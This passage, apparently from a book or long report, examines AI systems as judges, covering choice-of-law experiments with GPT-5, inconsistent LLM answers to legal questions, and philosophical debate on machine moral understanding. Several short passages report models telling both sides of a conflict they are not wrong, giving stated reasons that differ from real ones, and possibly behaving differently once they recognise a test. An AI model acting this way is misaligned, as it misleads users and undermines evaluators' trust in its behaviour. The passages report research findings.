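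*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026; accepted by a journal in October 2026) ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times. GPT-5 reached the designated answer in all 200 runs, while the judges reached it 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy affected neither, so the results below leave it out.

| Court | Place of accident | Where both lived | Designated answer | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
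| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas law (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska law (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska law (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas law (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

This time the model read the whole file, and its explanations were clear and accurate. It could not identify the source of the materials, and several times confidently attributed them to Cass Sunstein, so it had probably not memorised the answers. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79 and Llama 4 Maverick 75. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50, slightly below the judges.

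GPT-5 had a narrower job than most trial judges do. Its file contained findings of fact by a fictional Judge Simmons, who had stepped down, along with both sides' arguments and the full text of every source they cited. GPT-5 therefore did not have to decide whether Rodgers had been driving carelessly or whether Parker was exaggerating her pain. For the driver with the bleeding son, an equivalent file would already state how deep the cut was, how long an ambulance would have taken and which precedents mattered. Applying the law to settled facts is still a large part of what appeal courts do, and GPT-5 did it without an error in 200 attempts, which is impressive.

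#### Rule or standard?

The judges gave the designated answer more often under Wyoming's rule (10 of 13) than under South Dakota's standard (22 of 48). This difference does not establish that rules control judges better than standards do, because the two laws also differ in content. Wyoming's rule points to the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard points to the law of the parties' home. A judge who believed that the law of the place of the accident ought to apply would give the designated answer in Wyoming but not in South Dakota, whatever the law's form. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in a later summary of the study, report that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident.

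GPT-4.1's results show how badly the design can mislead. The model followed South Dakota's standard 100 per cent of the time and Wyoming's rule 0 per cent, probably because, as Posner and Saran suggest, it always treated the law of the shared home state as correct. These results could be misread as showing that standards bind language models and rules do not. The 50 per cent average could also be mistaken for random choice, when the model was applying the same mistaken idea every time.

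#### Was there a right answer?

The 52 per cent figure assumes that each version had one legally correct answer. That assumption is fairly safe for Wyoming but less so for South Dakota. South Dakota follows the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, under which courts consider where the injury and the careless conduct happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. Under the Restatement, a shared home state is also "likely" to have the most significant relationship when the issue is damages. Two South Dakota precedents in the file applied the law of the shared home state, but a lawyer could argue that both differed from this case, and other material in the file allowed exceptions.

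Posner and Saran therefore doubt that a judge in South Dakota who chose the place of the accident was necessarily wrong. One such judge listed the connections to Kansas: the crash, the rental car, the hospital and the rehabilitation. That reads like an ordinary exercise of judgment under a vague standard. This doubt affects most of the result, since 26 of the judges' 29 departures from the designated answer happened in South Dakota. Holste and Spamann (2025) argue more generally, in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, that variation researchers cannot explain in such experiments might come from the law as easily as from anything else.

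If the standard left room for choice, GPT-5's perfect score means that it made the same choice all 100 times on a question that divided human judges. That consistency could be read as accuracy or, equally, as a failure to detect that the question was open.

### When the same question gets different answers

Other researchers have found language models much less consistent, mostly by testing harder questions or older models. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each case into about a page, giving the facts, presenting the best arguments for each side at equal strength, and renaming the parties. They then asked three models each question twenty times, with identical wording and the randomness setting at zero.

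Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. o1 contradicted itself on 14 of a sample of 50 questions, though its randomness setting could not be turned down. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare these contradictions with a Virginia judge's use of a coin toss to settle a child custody dispute. The state's supreme court removed the judge from office.

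Language models can give contradictory answers when run more than once on the same case. A legal expert read pairs of these answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments. In a free speech case, for instance, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers varied on that point. The real judges had also disagreed about these cases. The models' inconsistency is still disturbing because nothing about the case explains it. The cause may be as trivial as the order in which a server adds up numbers, and the losing party would never learn that another run might have gone the other way.

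The data suggest that running each case twenty times and sending those with inconsistent answers to a human would work badly for a court. All three models gave inconsistent answers on only 24 of the 500 questions, and whether one model was inconsistent on a question was a poor predictor of whether another would be. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all twenty times on almost 90 per cent of questions that had divided a court of appeals, so a consistent answer does not show that a case is easy.

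GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 sided with the party that had won in court about 53 or 54 per cent of the time, and Gemini 1.5 about 46 per cent. The case summaries were deliberately balanced between the two sides, so there was little reason to expect much higher rates. The models agreed with one another far more often, between 70 and 79 per cent of the time. The summaries may have favoured one side after all, or similar training may have led the models to reach similar decisions. If training is the reason, a court that checks one model's decision against another's gets a less independent second opinion than it thinks.

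#### Changing the wording

Litigants phrase their questions in different ways, so sensitivity to wording may matter more than differences between identical runs. Most of the research concerns saying what a word in a legal text means to ordinary readers, a narrower task than deciding a whole case. American judges care a good deal about ordinary meaning. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that the models were trained on everything from novels to comment threads, so their answers might reflect how people use words.

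Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue against using chatbots to interpret legal texts and show with two scenarios that small edits to a question can easily change the answer. A model asked what a word means may also be repeating claims from dictionaries and web forums, which can differ from how people use the word. Jonathan Choi tested several models on five questions of interpretation, using 2,000 phrasings of each question. He found that the answers depended heavily on the phrasing and that the models often disagreed with one another.

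*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, covers more cases with fewer phrasings. It used 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether a satellite navigation unit damaged inside a car counts as a car "accessory". The researchers put each scenario to GPT-4 and fourteen other models whose weights anyone can download, wording the question in nine ways. For example, they swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", or asked whether the model agreed that the customer was covered. Slight changes of format sometimes led to completely different conclusions, which a party could exploit. The models' answers matched those of 1,338 people moderately at best.

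*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which did not use legal questions, finds that much of the sensitivity in such tests comes from crude scoring rather than from the models. This scoring marks a correct answer as wrong when the model words it unexpectedly. Purushothama and colleagues scored the probabilities of the first word of each answer, which might have the same problem, but they compared this method with reading the answers by hand and found it more reliable.

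*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that the methods give brittle and often arbitrary results. It also argues that, even if the results were stable, nobody has shown that they measure what a judge needs to know. Better models may well solve the first problem without solving the second.

There are signs that they are answering the first. Posner and Saran reworded GPT-5's instructions to say that it was in an experiment and that the details of the case were deliberate, and it still scored 100 per cent. But they tried only one rewording, compared with Choi's 2,000, and the designated answer was fairly plain. GPT-5 is also not OpenAI's newest model. The obvious next step would be to test current models on Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 split appeals, which have no plain answer.

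### Error or equity?

GPT-5 easily beat the judges if the benchmark is the law, but it fell short if the standard is how experienced judges decide cases. Which standard is right depends on why the judges departed from the designated answers.

Some of the judges departed from the designated answer by mistake rather than for equity. South Dakota law goes by where the parties lived at the time of the accident, but 14 of the 26 judges who departed there treated Parker and Rodgers as living in different states because Rodgers had moved afterwards. GPT-4o made the same mistake in more than half of its wrong answers, and GPT-5 never made it. Horvat's remorse is also hard to defend as a ground for reversal. Courts can consider remorse at sentencing, and formalists fear a system in which likeable defendants escape conviction for acts that others are convicted of.

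The damages cap provides the best evidence for the view that the judges used their legal discretion to prevent an injustice. Kansas law capped Parker's damages and Nebraska law did not. When Nebraska law was the designated answer, 70 per cent of the judges applied it. When Kansas law was, 68 per cent still applied Nebraska law. The judges seem to have wanted Parker to get her full $750,000 whatever the law was. Posner and Saran caution that the sample is too small to be sure, but the attitude is common among American judges. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and in 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas court struck down the cap used in it. GPT-5, by contrast, applied the cap to a disfigured woman's damages 100 times.

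Posner and Saran lean towards the judges, mainly because GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as law students did. They argue that since nobody thinks law students make better judges than judges do, GPT-4o must be the worse judge.

This argument is incomplete. Students might be better than judges at one part of the job, such as reading a precedent carefully and following it, and much worse at running a trial or knowing when a witness is lying. A new driver may obey speed limits more strictly than someone with thirty years' experience, but that alone doesn't tell us who drives better. The argument holds only if experience teaches judges when to depart from the law, and not merely that they can get away with it. Neither experiment tests this, and the second had no students.

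Posner and Saran also discuss evidence that points the other way. A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined bail in New York, where the law allowed judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted this much better than the judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. One reason is that many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, contrary to the law. Those judges presumably also thought they were doing justice, but defendants were jailed as a result.

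In Parker's case too, every extra dollar she receives in the name of equity comes from Rodgers or an insurer, and Rodgers might be the paramedic. Legislators who enact a cap have decided, rightly or wrongly, how to divide such losses, and a judge who quietly avoids the cap overrules them.

Posner and Saran observe that an AI judge built to match human judges would have to decide like a realist and write like a formalist, so its published reasons would not be its real ones. They doubt that any democracy would accept this from a machine, and it is not obvious why anyone should accept it from a person. None of the 17 South Dakota judges who applied Nebraska law when the designated answer was Kansas mentioned the cap. The two Wyoming judges who did the same both wrote that public policy justified an exception to the rule because of what the cap would do to Parker, a reason that Rodgers's lawyer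 could have attacked on appeal.

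## Could an AI system understand morality and justice?

When GPT-5 applied the damages cap to Beatrice Parker, it may have considered her hardship and concluded that the law did not allow for it, or the hardship may have played no part in its decision. The verdict would be the same either way, so telling these possibilities apart requires some account of what moral understanding is.

### Six abilities

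The philosopher Alison Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose that the court really should excuse the driver who was rushing her son to hospital, and that the reason is the serious danger she reasonably believed he was in. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, holds that somebody who understands this believes both the verdict and the reason, and in the right circumstances can do six things:

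1. Follow another person's explanation of why the court should excuse her.
2. Explain it in their own words.
3. Reach the verdict from the facts about the danger.
4. Reach the right verdict in a similar case, such as that of the woman escaping a forest fire.
5. Give the right reason when they know only the verdict.
6. Give the right reason for the verdict in the similar case.

Moral understanding requires both the verdict and the reason for it to be true. Someone who fluently explains why courts should fine people for their religion has no moral understanding of the matter.

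Hills contrasts moral understanding with moral knowledge from testimony. A new magistrate might ask a wise colleague about the speeding case and hear only "let her off". If the colleague is reliable, the magistrate now knows what to do. But she can't explain the decision to the prosecutor, and she will need to ask again when the forest-fire case arrives. Understanding is more like knowing how to ride a bicycle, which people learn mostly by practice and hardly at all from descriptions.

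Relying on testimony is sometimes nothing to be ashamed of. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but only recognises the blatant kind. When women he knows tell him that a man is sexist, Peter often can't see why, and Jones thinks he should believe them anyway. Peter has the right values and can learn the right verdicts from others, but he can't extend them to new cases.

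A machine that works from a list of exceptions may similarly excuse someone who speeds to hospital with a grazed knee but fine the woman escaping the fire. To get both cases right, the decider has to see what good excuses have in common and when other concerns outweigh them. Equity consists largely of such judgments. If the mother had driven at 110 past a school at closing time, for example, her son would have been in just as much danger, but she would also have endangered the children crossing the road.

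Some philosophers think Hills puts too much weight on explaining. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that the abilities Hills describes leave out the importance of first-person experience. A person may see at once that a joke was cruel but be unable to say why. If Sliwa is right, a language model's fluent explanations are weaker evidence of moral understanding than they seem, and the fact that it has not lived a life may be a more serious obstacle.

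### Searle's room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply given in the book and passes it back. The answers are so good that the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word.

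Searle argued that a computer is in the same position as the man. It handles symbols according to their form, and form alone doesn't supply meaning, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding. If somebody passed in the papers of the speeding case, the man might send out an excellent judgment without knowing whether it concerned a bleeding child or a garden fence.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the book and notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. No single neuron in a judge's brain understands law either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. Defenders of the reply say that his head would contain a second system that understands Chinese without his knowing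 it. The intuition that this is absurd may not be worth much, because a man who had memorised a book of that size would be very unlike ordinary people.

Searle's Chinese room argument applies to understanding of any kind, not only moral understanding. If it works, an AI system doesn't understand "ambulance" or "Tuesday" any more than it understands "unjust". The argument therefore gives no reason to let machines calculate taxes while keeping them away from sentencing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, remarks that interest in Searle's room has faded because people are content with digital assistants that do what they are told. Véliz thinks morality is different, and the arguments below are all attempts to explain why.

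### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments in 2015 against weapons that choose their own targets. Both would apply to an AI judge in a murder trial. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the legal scholar John Danaher's blog, sets out one of them like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that people could write it down as a complete list of principles.
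2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

The second premise has respectable support. The philosopher John McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, there will always be cases in which applying it mechanically strikes people as wrong. People who try to define "reasonable excuse" face a similar difficulty.

Danaher disputes the other premise, arguing that a machine that learns from past cases doesn't need anyone to write the principles down. This reply has become much stronger since 2015, because language models can tell a grazed knee from a severed artery without anyone having written rules for doing so. A critic could insist that a trained network is a code, one that is extremely long and that nobody can read. But the connections in a human brain might be a code in that sense too, and the argument would then also rule out human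 judgment.

The trio's other argument is harder to answer because it applies even if the machine gets every verdict right. They imagine a racist who enlists when his country fights a just war against people he hates. He shoots only legitimate targets and breaks no rule of war, but he does it because he enjoys killing members of that race. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, even though a better man would have fired the same shots. The courtroom equivalent is a magistrate who excuses the driver because he finds her attractive.

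Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise a related problem, which is that a machine can't act for the right reasons because it can't act for reasons at all. To act for a reason, an agent needs a belief and a desire, or at least the attitude of taking a fact to count in favour of an action, and they think a machine has none of these. They regard this as a serious objection to autonomous weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

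*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) accepts that autonomous weapons don't act for reasons and treats this as an advantage. Soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or revenge, so a weapon that *cannot* act for a wrong reason may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. The same argument could apply to an AI judge that can't take bribes or come to dislike somebody, though it may have copied the dislikes of earlier judges.

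A more ambitious reply denies that machines must lack reasons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that we identify beliefs and desires mostly by what they do. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, but the belief leads a traveller to Zurich to pack her passport. In Semler's view, an agent that helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right acts for a moral reason, whether or not it feels anything. Whether a given machine can have reasons is then partly a factual question about what goes on inside it, so we can't rule this out by reflection alone.

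### Moral zombies

Véliz thinks AI systems lack the feelings that moral understanding requires. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without being sad. Véliz says a zombie could give to charity or betray a friend, but would never feel pleasure at the gift or guilt about the betrayal. In Véliz's view, algorithms already resemble zombies in some of their work, because they help decide who gets a job and who goes to jail without feeling anything.

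Véliz argues that an agent must value something to act for a moral reason, and that it must be able to feel to value anything. Without feeling, its "values" are only items on a list with numbers attached. On this view, algorithms can't act for moral reasons because they can't feel. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to *her* reason if it has never been in pain. Similarly, a robot that carries someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, since it has no idea what aching arms are like.

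Language models now show outward signs of responding to reasons, which weakens part of Véliz's case. In 2021 Véliz could reasonably write that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and can only program it differently. Suttle and Lillis have since measured how far opposing arguments sway language models acting as judges, and the arguments swayed every model they tested. Véliz could fairly reply that an argument which changes a model's output hasn't made the model care, but the case would then rest entirely on feeling.

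Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that feeling matters. Many are intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but they feel no remorse or sympathy and seem unable to appreciate morality. Semler suggests other explanations. Psychopaths may fully understand that cruelty is wrong but lack the motivation to avoid it. Or they may have broader difficulties in governing themselves, which would affect their moral conduct even if their feelings were normal. Since psychopaths differ from other people in several ways, their example can't establish which difference causes their moral failings.

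Semler's main reply draws on Hills. An agent follows an explanation, gives one and extends it to a new case by reasoning, and none of these obviously requires experience. People also understand many wrongs they have never suffered. A judge who has never been a refugee can see why a person's refugee status matters morally. Nobody knows what pain is like for an octopus, but many people can explain why tormenting one would be wrong.

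Véliz had anticipated something like this. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because knowing what *some* pain is like is enough to build on. Semler finds this puzzling, because it doesn't explain how a little experience of pain could lead to an understanding of the rest of morality. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach a person what severe depression is like, and a depressed person might well object to a friend who claims that it does. The friend needs to listen, read or think. Semler admits that this doesn't settle whether moral understanding could exist without consciousness. Every being known to have moral understanding is also conscious, so the claim remains speculative.

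The dispute matters most in sentencing. Choosing between three years in prison and five involves some sense of what two more years would be like, so Weizenbaum's followers worry about a judge that has never been afraid. But very few judges have been to prison. They learn about it from reports, visits and the people who come before them, and a language model has been trained on more prisoners' memoirs than any living judge has read. A judge who reads those memoirs, however, has at least been bored, lonely and frightened. Semler advises anybody who wants to keep robot judges away from sentencing to say exactly what consciousness contributes to the decision, rather than assume it contributes something. Nobody has yet given a very precise answer, though there may be one.

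### Standing behind a judgment

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years in worse health. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam can't decide, so a friend recommends an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, which reproduces the advice of an expert panel very accurately. Adam does what it tells him and sleeps well that night.

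Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, yet nobody would think badly of Brian, another character, for using an app to work out his mortgage payments. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that the cases differ because a moral problem belongs to a particular person in a way that a sum does not. Anyone competent could do Brian's arithmetic for him, but if Adam later feels remorse, it will be about what he himself did, whoever advised him.

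The same account explains why people weigh moral advice by its source. One speaker may have "something to say" about grief while another using the same words does not, because the first can stand behind them through how he has lived and how seriously he speaks. Sparrow argues that a machine can't do this because it has no life that guilt could ruin or forgiveness could change, and no face or body through which others could tell real remorse from an imitation. It can therefore be neither wise nor foolish, and at best it can advise people as a book does.

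One reply is that the story shows what is wrong with Adam. He accepted a verdict on testimony, without its reasons, which Hills thinks falls short of the ideal. He would have been just as shallow if he had obeyed a wise uncle without thinking. If the app had explained itself and Adam had argued with it at length, he would seem less shallow. Sparrow would still say that the app's explanation lacked authority, but a person who has followed an explanation and found it sound doesn't need to take it on anyone's authority.

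Another reply, specific to courts, is that the law tries hard to make judgment impersonal in the sense that Sparrow denies to ethics. The driver should get the same result whichever magistrate is sitting, and she has grounds for complaint if the result depends on the magistrate's life story. Many litigants never see the appeal judges who decide their cases on paper. A judge with a paralysed face could surely be wise, so requiring expressive features seems too demanding.

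Remorse is harder to dismiss. A judge who learns that she jailed an innocent man may feel remorse for the rest of her life, and Sparrow struggles to imagine a machine doing the same. But remorse comes after the decision. It shows how seriously the judge took the decision, and it matters a lot to whether she is the kind of being we can blame, which is a separate question. It doesn't obviously show that, when she decided, she understood the reasons better than a decision-maker that will never feel remorse.

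### A sense of justice in a network

These arguments all try to find something that people have and machines must lack. Solum starts instead from a similarity. A human brain is a network of neurons, and it supports a sense of justice that responds to what people deserve and to how benefits and burdens fall on them. If one kind of network can do this, perhaps an artificial one can too. He applies the same reasoning to equity. A system that learns may be able to make exceptions for unusual cases, even if a rule-based program can't. He adds that human regulators may not be especially good at equity either.

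The human example is a good argument against the claim that no network could have a sense of justice, but it does much less to show that the networks people actually build will acquire one. People have bodies and spend years among parents and playmates who protest when they get less than their share, whereas a language model learns from text and its developers' corrections. The human example can't settle the dispute over whether that training also produces a sense of justice.

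In *Can judging be automated?*, a 2018 Axios article, the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr doubts that an AI system could understand morality and justice, arguing that machines can learn from data what *is*, but not what *ought* to be. The law professor Ryan Calo adds that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens, but would not have realised decades later that the decision was wrong.

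The example is a weaker objection to language models than to the systems of 2018, because text contains many claims about what ought to be. Even training data from before 1857 would have included the abolitionists' arguments, which were also available to the judges. A greater worry is that a model might have discounted those arguments because they were rare, even though they were better. If it weighted opinions by how often they appeared, it would have reached the majority view of its day, as the Court did.

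### Rawls without feelings

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make the most developed recent case that an AI system could have a sense of justice. They start from the American philosopher John Rawls's view that people count as full and equal members of a political society because they have two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could in principle have both without feeling anything.

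Rawls described a sense of justice as the capacity to understand principles of justice, to apply them, and normally to act *from* them and not merely in accordance with them. Understanding and applying them are the easier parts. Rawls expected ordinary citizens to learn the principles at school, so he can't have meant a very deep understanding, and an examiner could test a machine on both abilities.

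Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that training could give a machine the commitment Rawls wanted when he required citizens to act from the principles, even though that condition seems to require feeling. Rawls worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and will defect as soon as the balance of power shifts, so he needed commitment that holds up when justice becomes inconvenient. Researchers could test a system for this by placing it in the majority in a simulated vote, then in the minority, and seeing whether it supports the same fair terms both times. No one can rerun a human life in this way. Kant thought that people can't be certain even of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand proof from a machine that no human could supply.

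One of the paper's examples suggests that reliability isn't quite the same as commitment. The example is a monitor that blocks the system's unjust proposals before it can act on them, which the paper lists among the mechanisms that might play the role of human motives. A thief who never steals because a guard always stops him is very reliable, but nobody would call him honest. If the monitor counts as part of the system, one can say that the system as a whole is committed to justice, much as Searle's critics say that the room as a whole understands Chinese, though people who reject that argument will probably reject this one too.

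A different objection is that a machine that feels nothing could not have a conception of the good, because nothing could go well or badly for it, any more than for a spreadsheet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that some people's deepest aims have little to do with feeling. An artist may care only about her work and not about her own happiness. A machine might likewise have aims that it revises and pursues. But the capacity for a conception of the good seems less important for judging than a sense of justice, since that capacity bears mainly on whether the machine would have claims of its own against the rest of society.

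Rawls's aim also limits what the argument can show. He wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite disagreeing about the mind and the soul, so his account can't include a contested theory on which desire requires feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use this to exclude a sentience requirement from that conception. But it follows only that a society shouldn't build such a theory into its political definition of a person, which leaves open whether Véliz's theory is true.

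They don't believe that current AI systems have either of Rawls's two moral powers, or that the powers will appear simply because models grow; somebody would have to design for them. Rawls also thought of people exercising these powers over a whole life, so they belong to a being that lasts. An AI judge that remembered nothing from one case to the next would be a poor candidate, even if each of its judgments were excellent.

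### Tests of moral reasoning

Language models now do well when people judge their moral advice by how it reads. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used fifty dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in *The New York Times*. Nine hundred Americans rated Appiah's advice and GPT-4o's, and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The raters were members of the public, and the study measured how good the advice seemed to them, which may differ from how good it was.

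Chiu and colleagues (2025) built MoReBench to test moral reasoning itself. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria, written by experts, for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid, such as noticing a particular person's interest or weighing two considerations against each other. A model can score highly with either verdict if it reasons well. Neither skill in mathematics and coding nor larger size reliably predicted a better score. The models also leaned towards certain theories, among them the utilitarian view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. An AI judge with such a leaning would apply it in every case where the law left a choice.

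*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov et al., 2025) compared six leading models with professional philosophers and with people who had no training in ethics. Each answer was scored on whether it picked out the morally relevant facts, gave them sensible weight, explained why they mattered, reached a coherent judgment and noticed when information was missing. In the first experiment, which used standard short dilemmas, the models generally did better than the untrained people. In the second, which used new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than the untrained people.

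The second experiment is much closer to a court's work. A standard dilemma contains almost only the relevant facts, so its writer has already done part of the moral thinking by selecting them. A real case file also contains irrelevant material, such as parking receipts, and an important fact, such as a nurse's note that the boy had lost a lot of blood, may not appear until page 40.

Other studies change a question's wording but not the moral facts. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) first compared the answers of several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans to 22 dilemmas. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than the people did. In a follow-up with 474 people, the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most of the models, unlike the people, were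 biased towards "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. An AI judge with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should the court fine her?" and "Should the court excuse her?" The bias probably came from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, which suggests that developers could remove it.

Models may also agree with whoever is asking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) presented models with moral conflicts from each side in turn, and in 48 per cent of cases the models told both sides that they were not in the wrong. This should be less of a problem in court, where both accounts would be in the same file, but a driver who asked a chatbot beforehand whether she had a good excuse might still be wrongly told that she did.

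All these tests used models that are at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar write that leading models now apply moral considerations more consistently across different framings than typical human subjects do. Cheung and colleagues found the opposite, and improvements in the models may explain part of the difference. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also mention a 2026 reassessment of the MoReBench data that reaches more optimistic conclusions than the original. Repeating the buried-facts experiment with current models and real case files would help most.

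### What behaviour can show

Some of Hills's abilities are much easier to test than others. A model can follow an explanation of why the driver deserves to be excused, restate it in other words, and give a reason for a verdict it is given. But it was trained on millions of explanations, so its success may reflect memory more than understanding.

Extending a reason to an unfamiliar case is better evidence of moral understanding. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) suggests looking for cases that resemble familiar ones in misleading ways. For example, a man donating sperm so that his infertile son can have a child raises real questions about what it means to be both father and grandfather. A model that objected to incest would be reacting to the words and missing the situation. The forest fire and the grazed knee could serve the same purpose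 for the speeding statute, because the fire looks unlike the accepted excuses and the knee looks too much like them.

Failures are often more informative than successes. If a model's answer flips when "yes" and "no" swap places, then the boy's injury isn't what decides the case, even if it appears in the written reasons. Hills doesn't require perfection, and human judges also make mistakes when they are tired or a question is confusing. But a mistake that follows the wording and ignores the facts is a sign that the reason and the verdict aren't properly connected.

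Passing a test is less conclusive than failing it, because a model may recognise the test and behave differently outside it. Its stated reasons may also differ from its real ones, as the experiments with hidden hints showed. Researchers can partly address these doubts by examining the model's internal activity. They can find the activity that represents the boy's danger, suppress it, and see whether the model still excuses his mother. If the verdict changes, that is some evidence that the model excused her because of the danger, which is roughly what Purves, Jenkins and Strawser said a machine could never do.

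These tests would not satisfy Véliz, because a moral zombie by definition behaves exactly like a person and would pass all of them. Searle's man in the room would pass them too. If Hills's account is right, we can hope to find out, case by case, how much a particular system understands. But if understanding requires feeling, we would need to know whether the system feels anything, and there is no agreed test for that.

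## If an AI judge reached the right result, would anything be missing?

A court can assess the quality of a machine's rulings even if it never finds out whether the machine understands justice. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that good rulings are enough. People would use a program that diagnosed illnesses reliably without first settling whether it really thinks. He says they should likewise accept a program as a judge if it writes judicial opinions well enough.

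### Judging a judge by the output

Volokh's test takes its name from John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. Organisers give the same cases to an AI system and to, say, ten ordinary judges. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, then reads all the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. The system passes if it does at least as well as the average judge, because the judge it would replace is probably average too. A system proposed for the Supreme Court would be compared with stronger judges.

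Each panel member reports only whether an opinion persuaded them that its result was right, which is a stricter standard than admiring it as clever work. They don't mark the opinions for correctness because they may disagree about what is correct. To test findings of fact, the contestants would instead watch recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later.

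Volokh thinks that a machine able to win brief-writing contests against lawyers would need only one more part to become a judge: a way to estimate how persuasive an opinion is. It would write the best opinion it could for each possible result and issue the one it rated most persuasive. In the speeding case, it would write one opinion excusing the mother and one fining her, then compare them.

Volokh would introduce such a system gradually, the way a law firm comes to trust a junior lawyer. A partner checks every document at first, until the firm makes a single decision to trust the lawyer's judgment and stop checking. If the AI system passed the test and human judges almost never changed its drafts, a court could make the same decision about the system. Arbitration would be a good place to start, because a consumer group and a business group could agree in advance on a set of test cases and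 acceptable answers. Replacing judges in American courts would generally require constitutional amendments, and Volokh thinks such a large change should need that much support.

The gains from an AI judge could be large. If it were cheap and fast, it would help people who can't afford a long lawsuit. It would have no friendships with lawyers and wouldn't have to run for election. It could also give full written reasons for every ruling, whereas busy judges often give only one line.

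Kieffaber argues in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2026) that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute as written, have to welcome AI judges. He imagines a country founded in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Judge.AI can also advise people in advance, so a driver could ask whether an excuse would count before relying on it. The argument only challenges people who believe a judge's whole job is to apply the text, and a textualist can still want a person to do that job for one of the reasons below.

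Volokh's choice of persuasion as the standard risks rewarding eloquence without wisdom, a danger he traces back to Cicero. He answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders. But a machine might be much better at persuasion than any lawyer they have met. If it could persuade the panel just as easily that the mother should pay or that she shouldn't, their agreement would be poor evidence of who was right. The organisers could check for this by giving half the panel the machine's best opinion for the other side. If both halves were persuaded, the test would have measured the machine's skill at advocacy.

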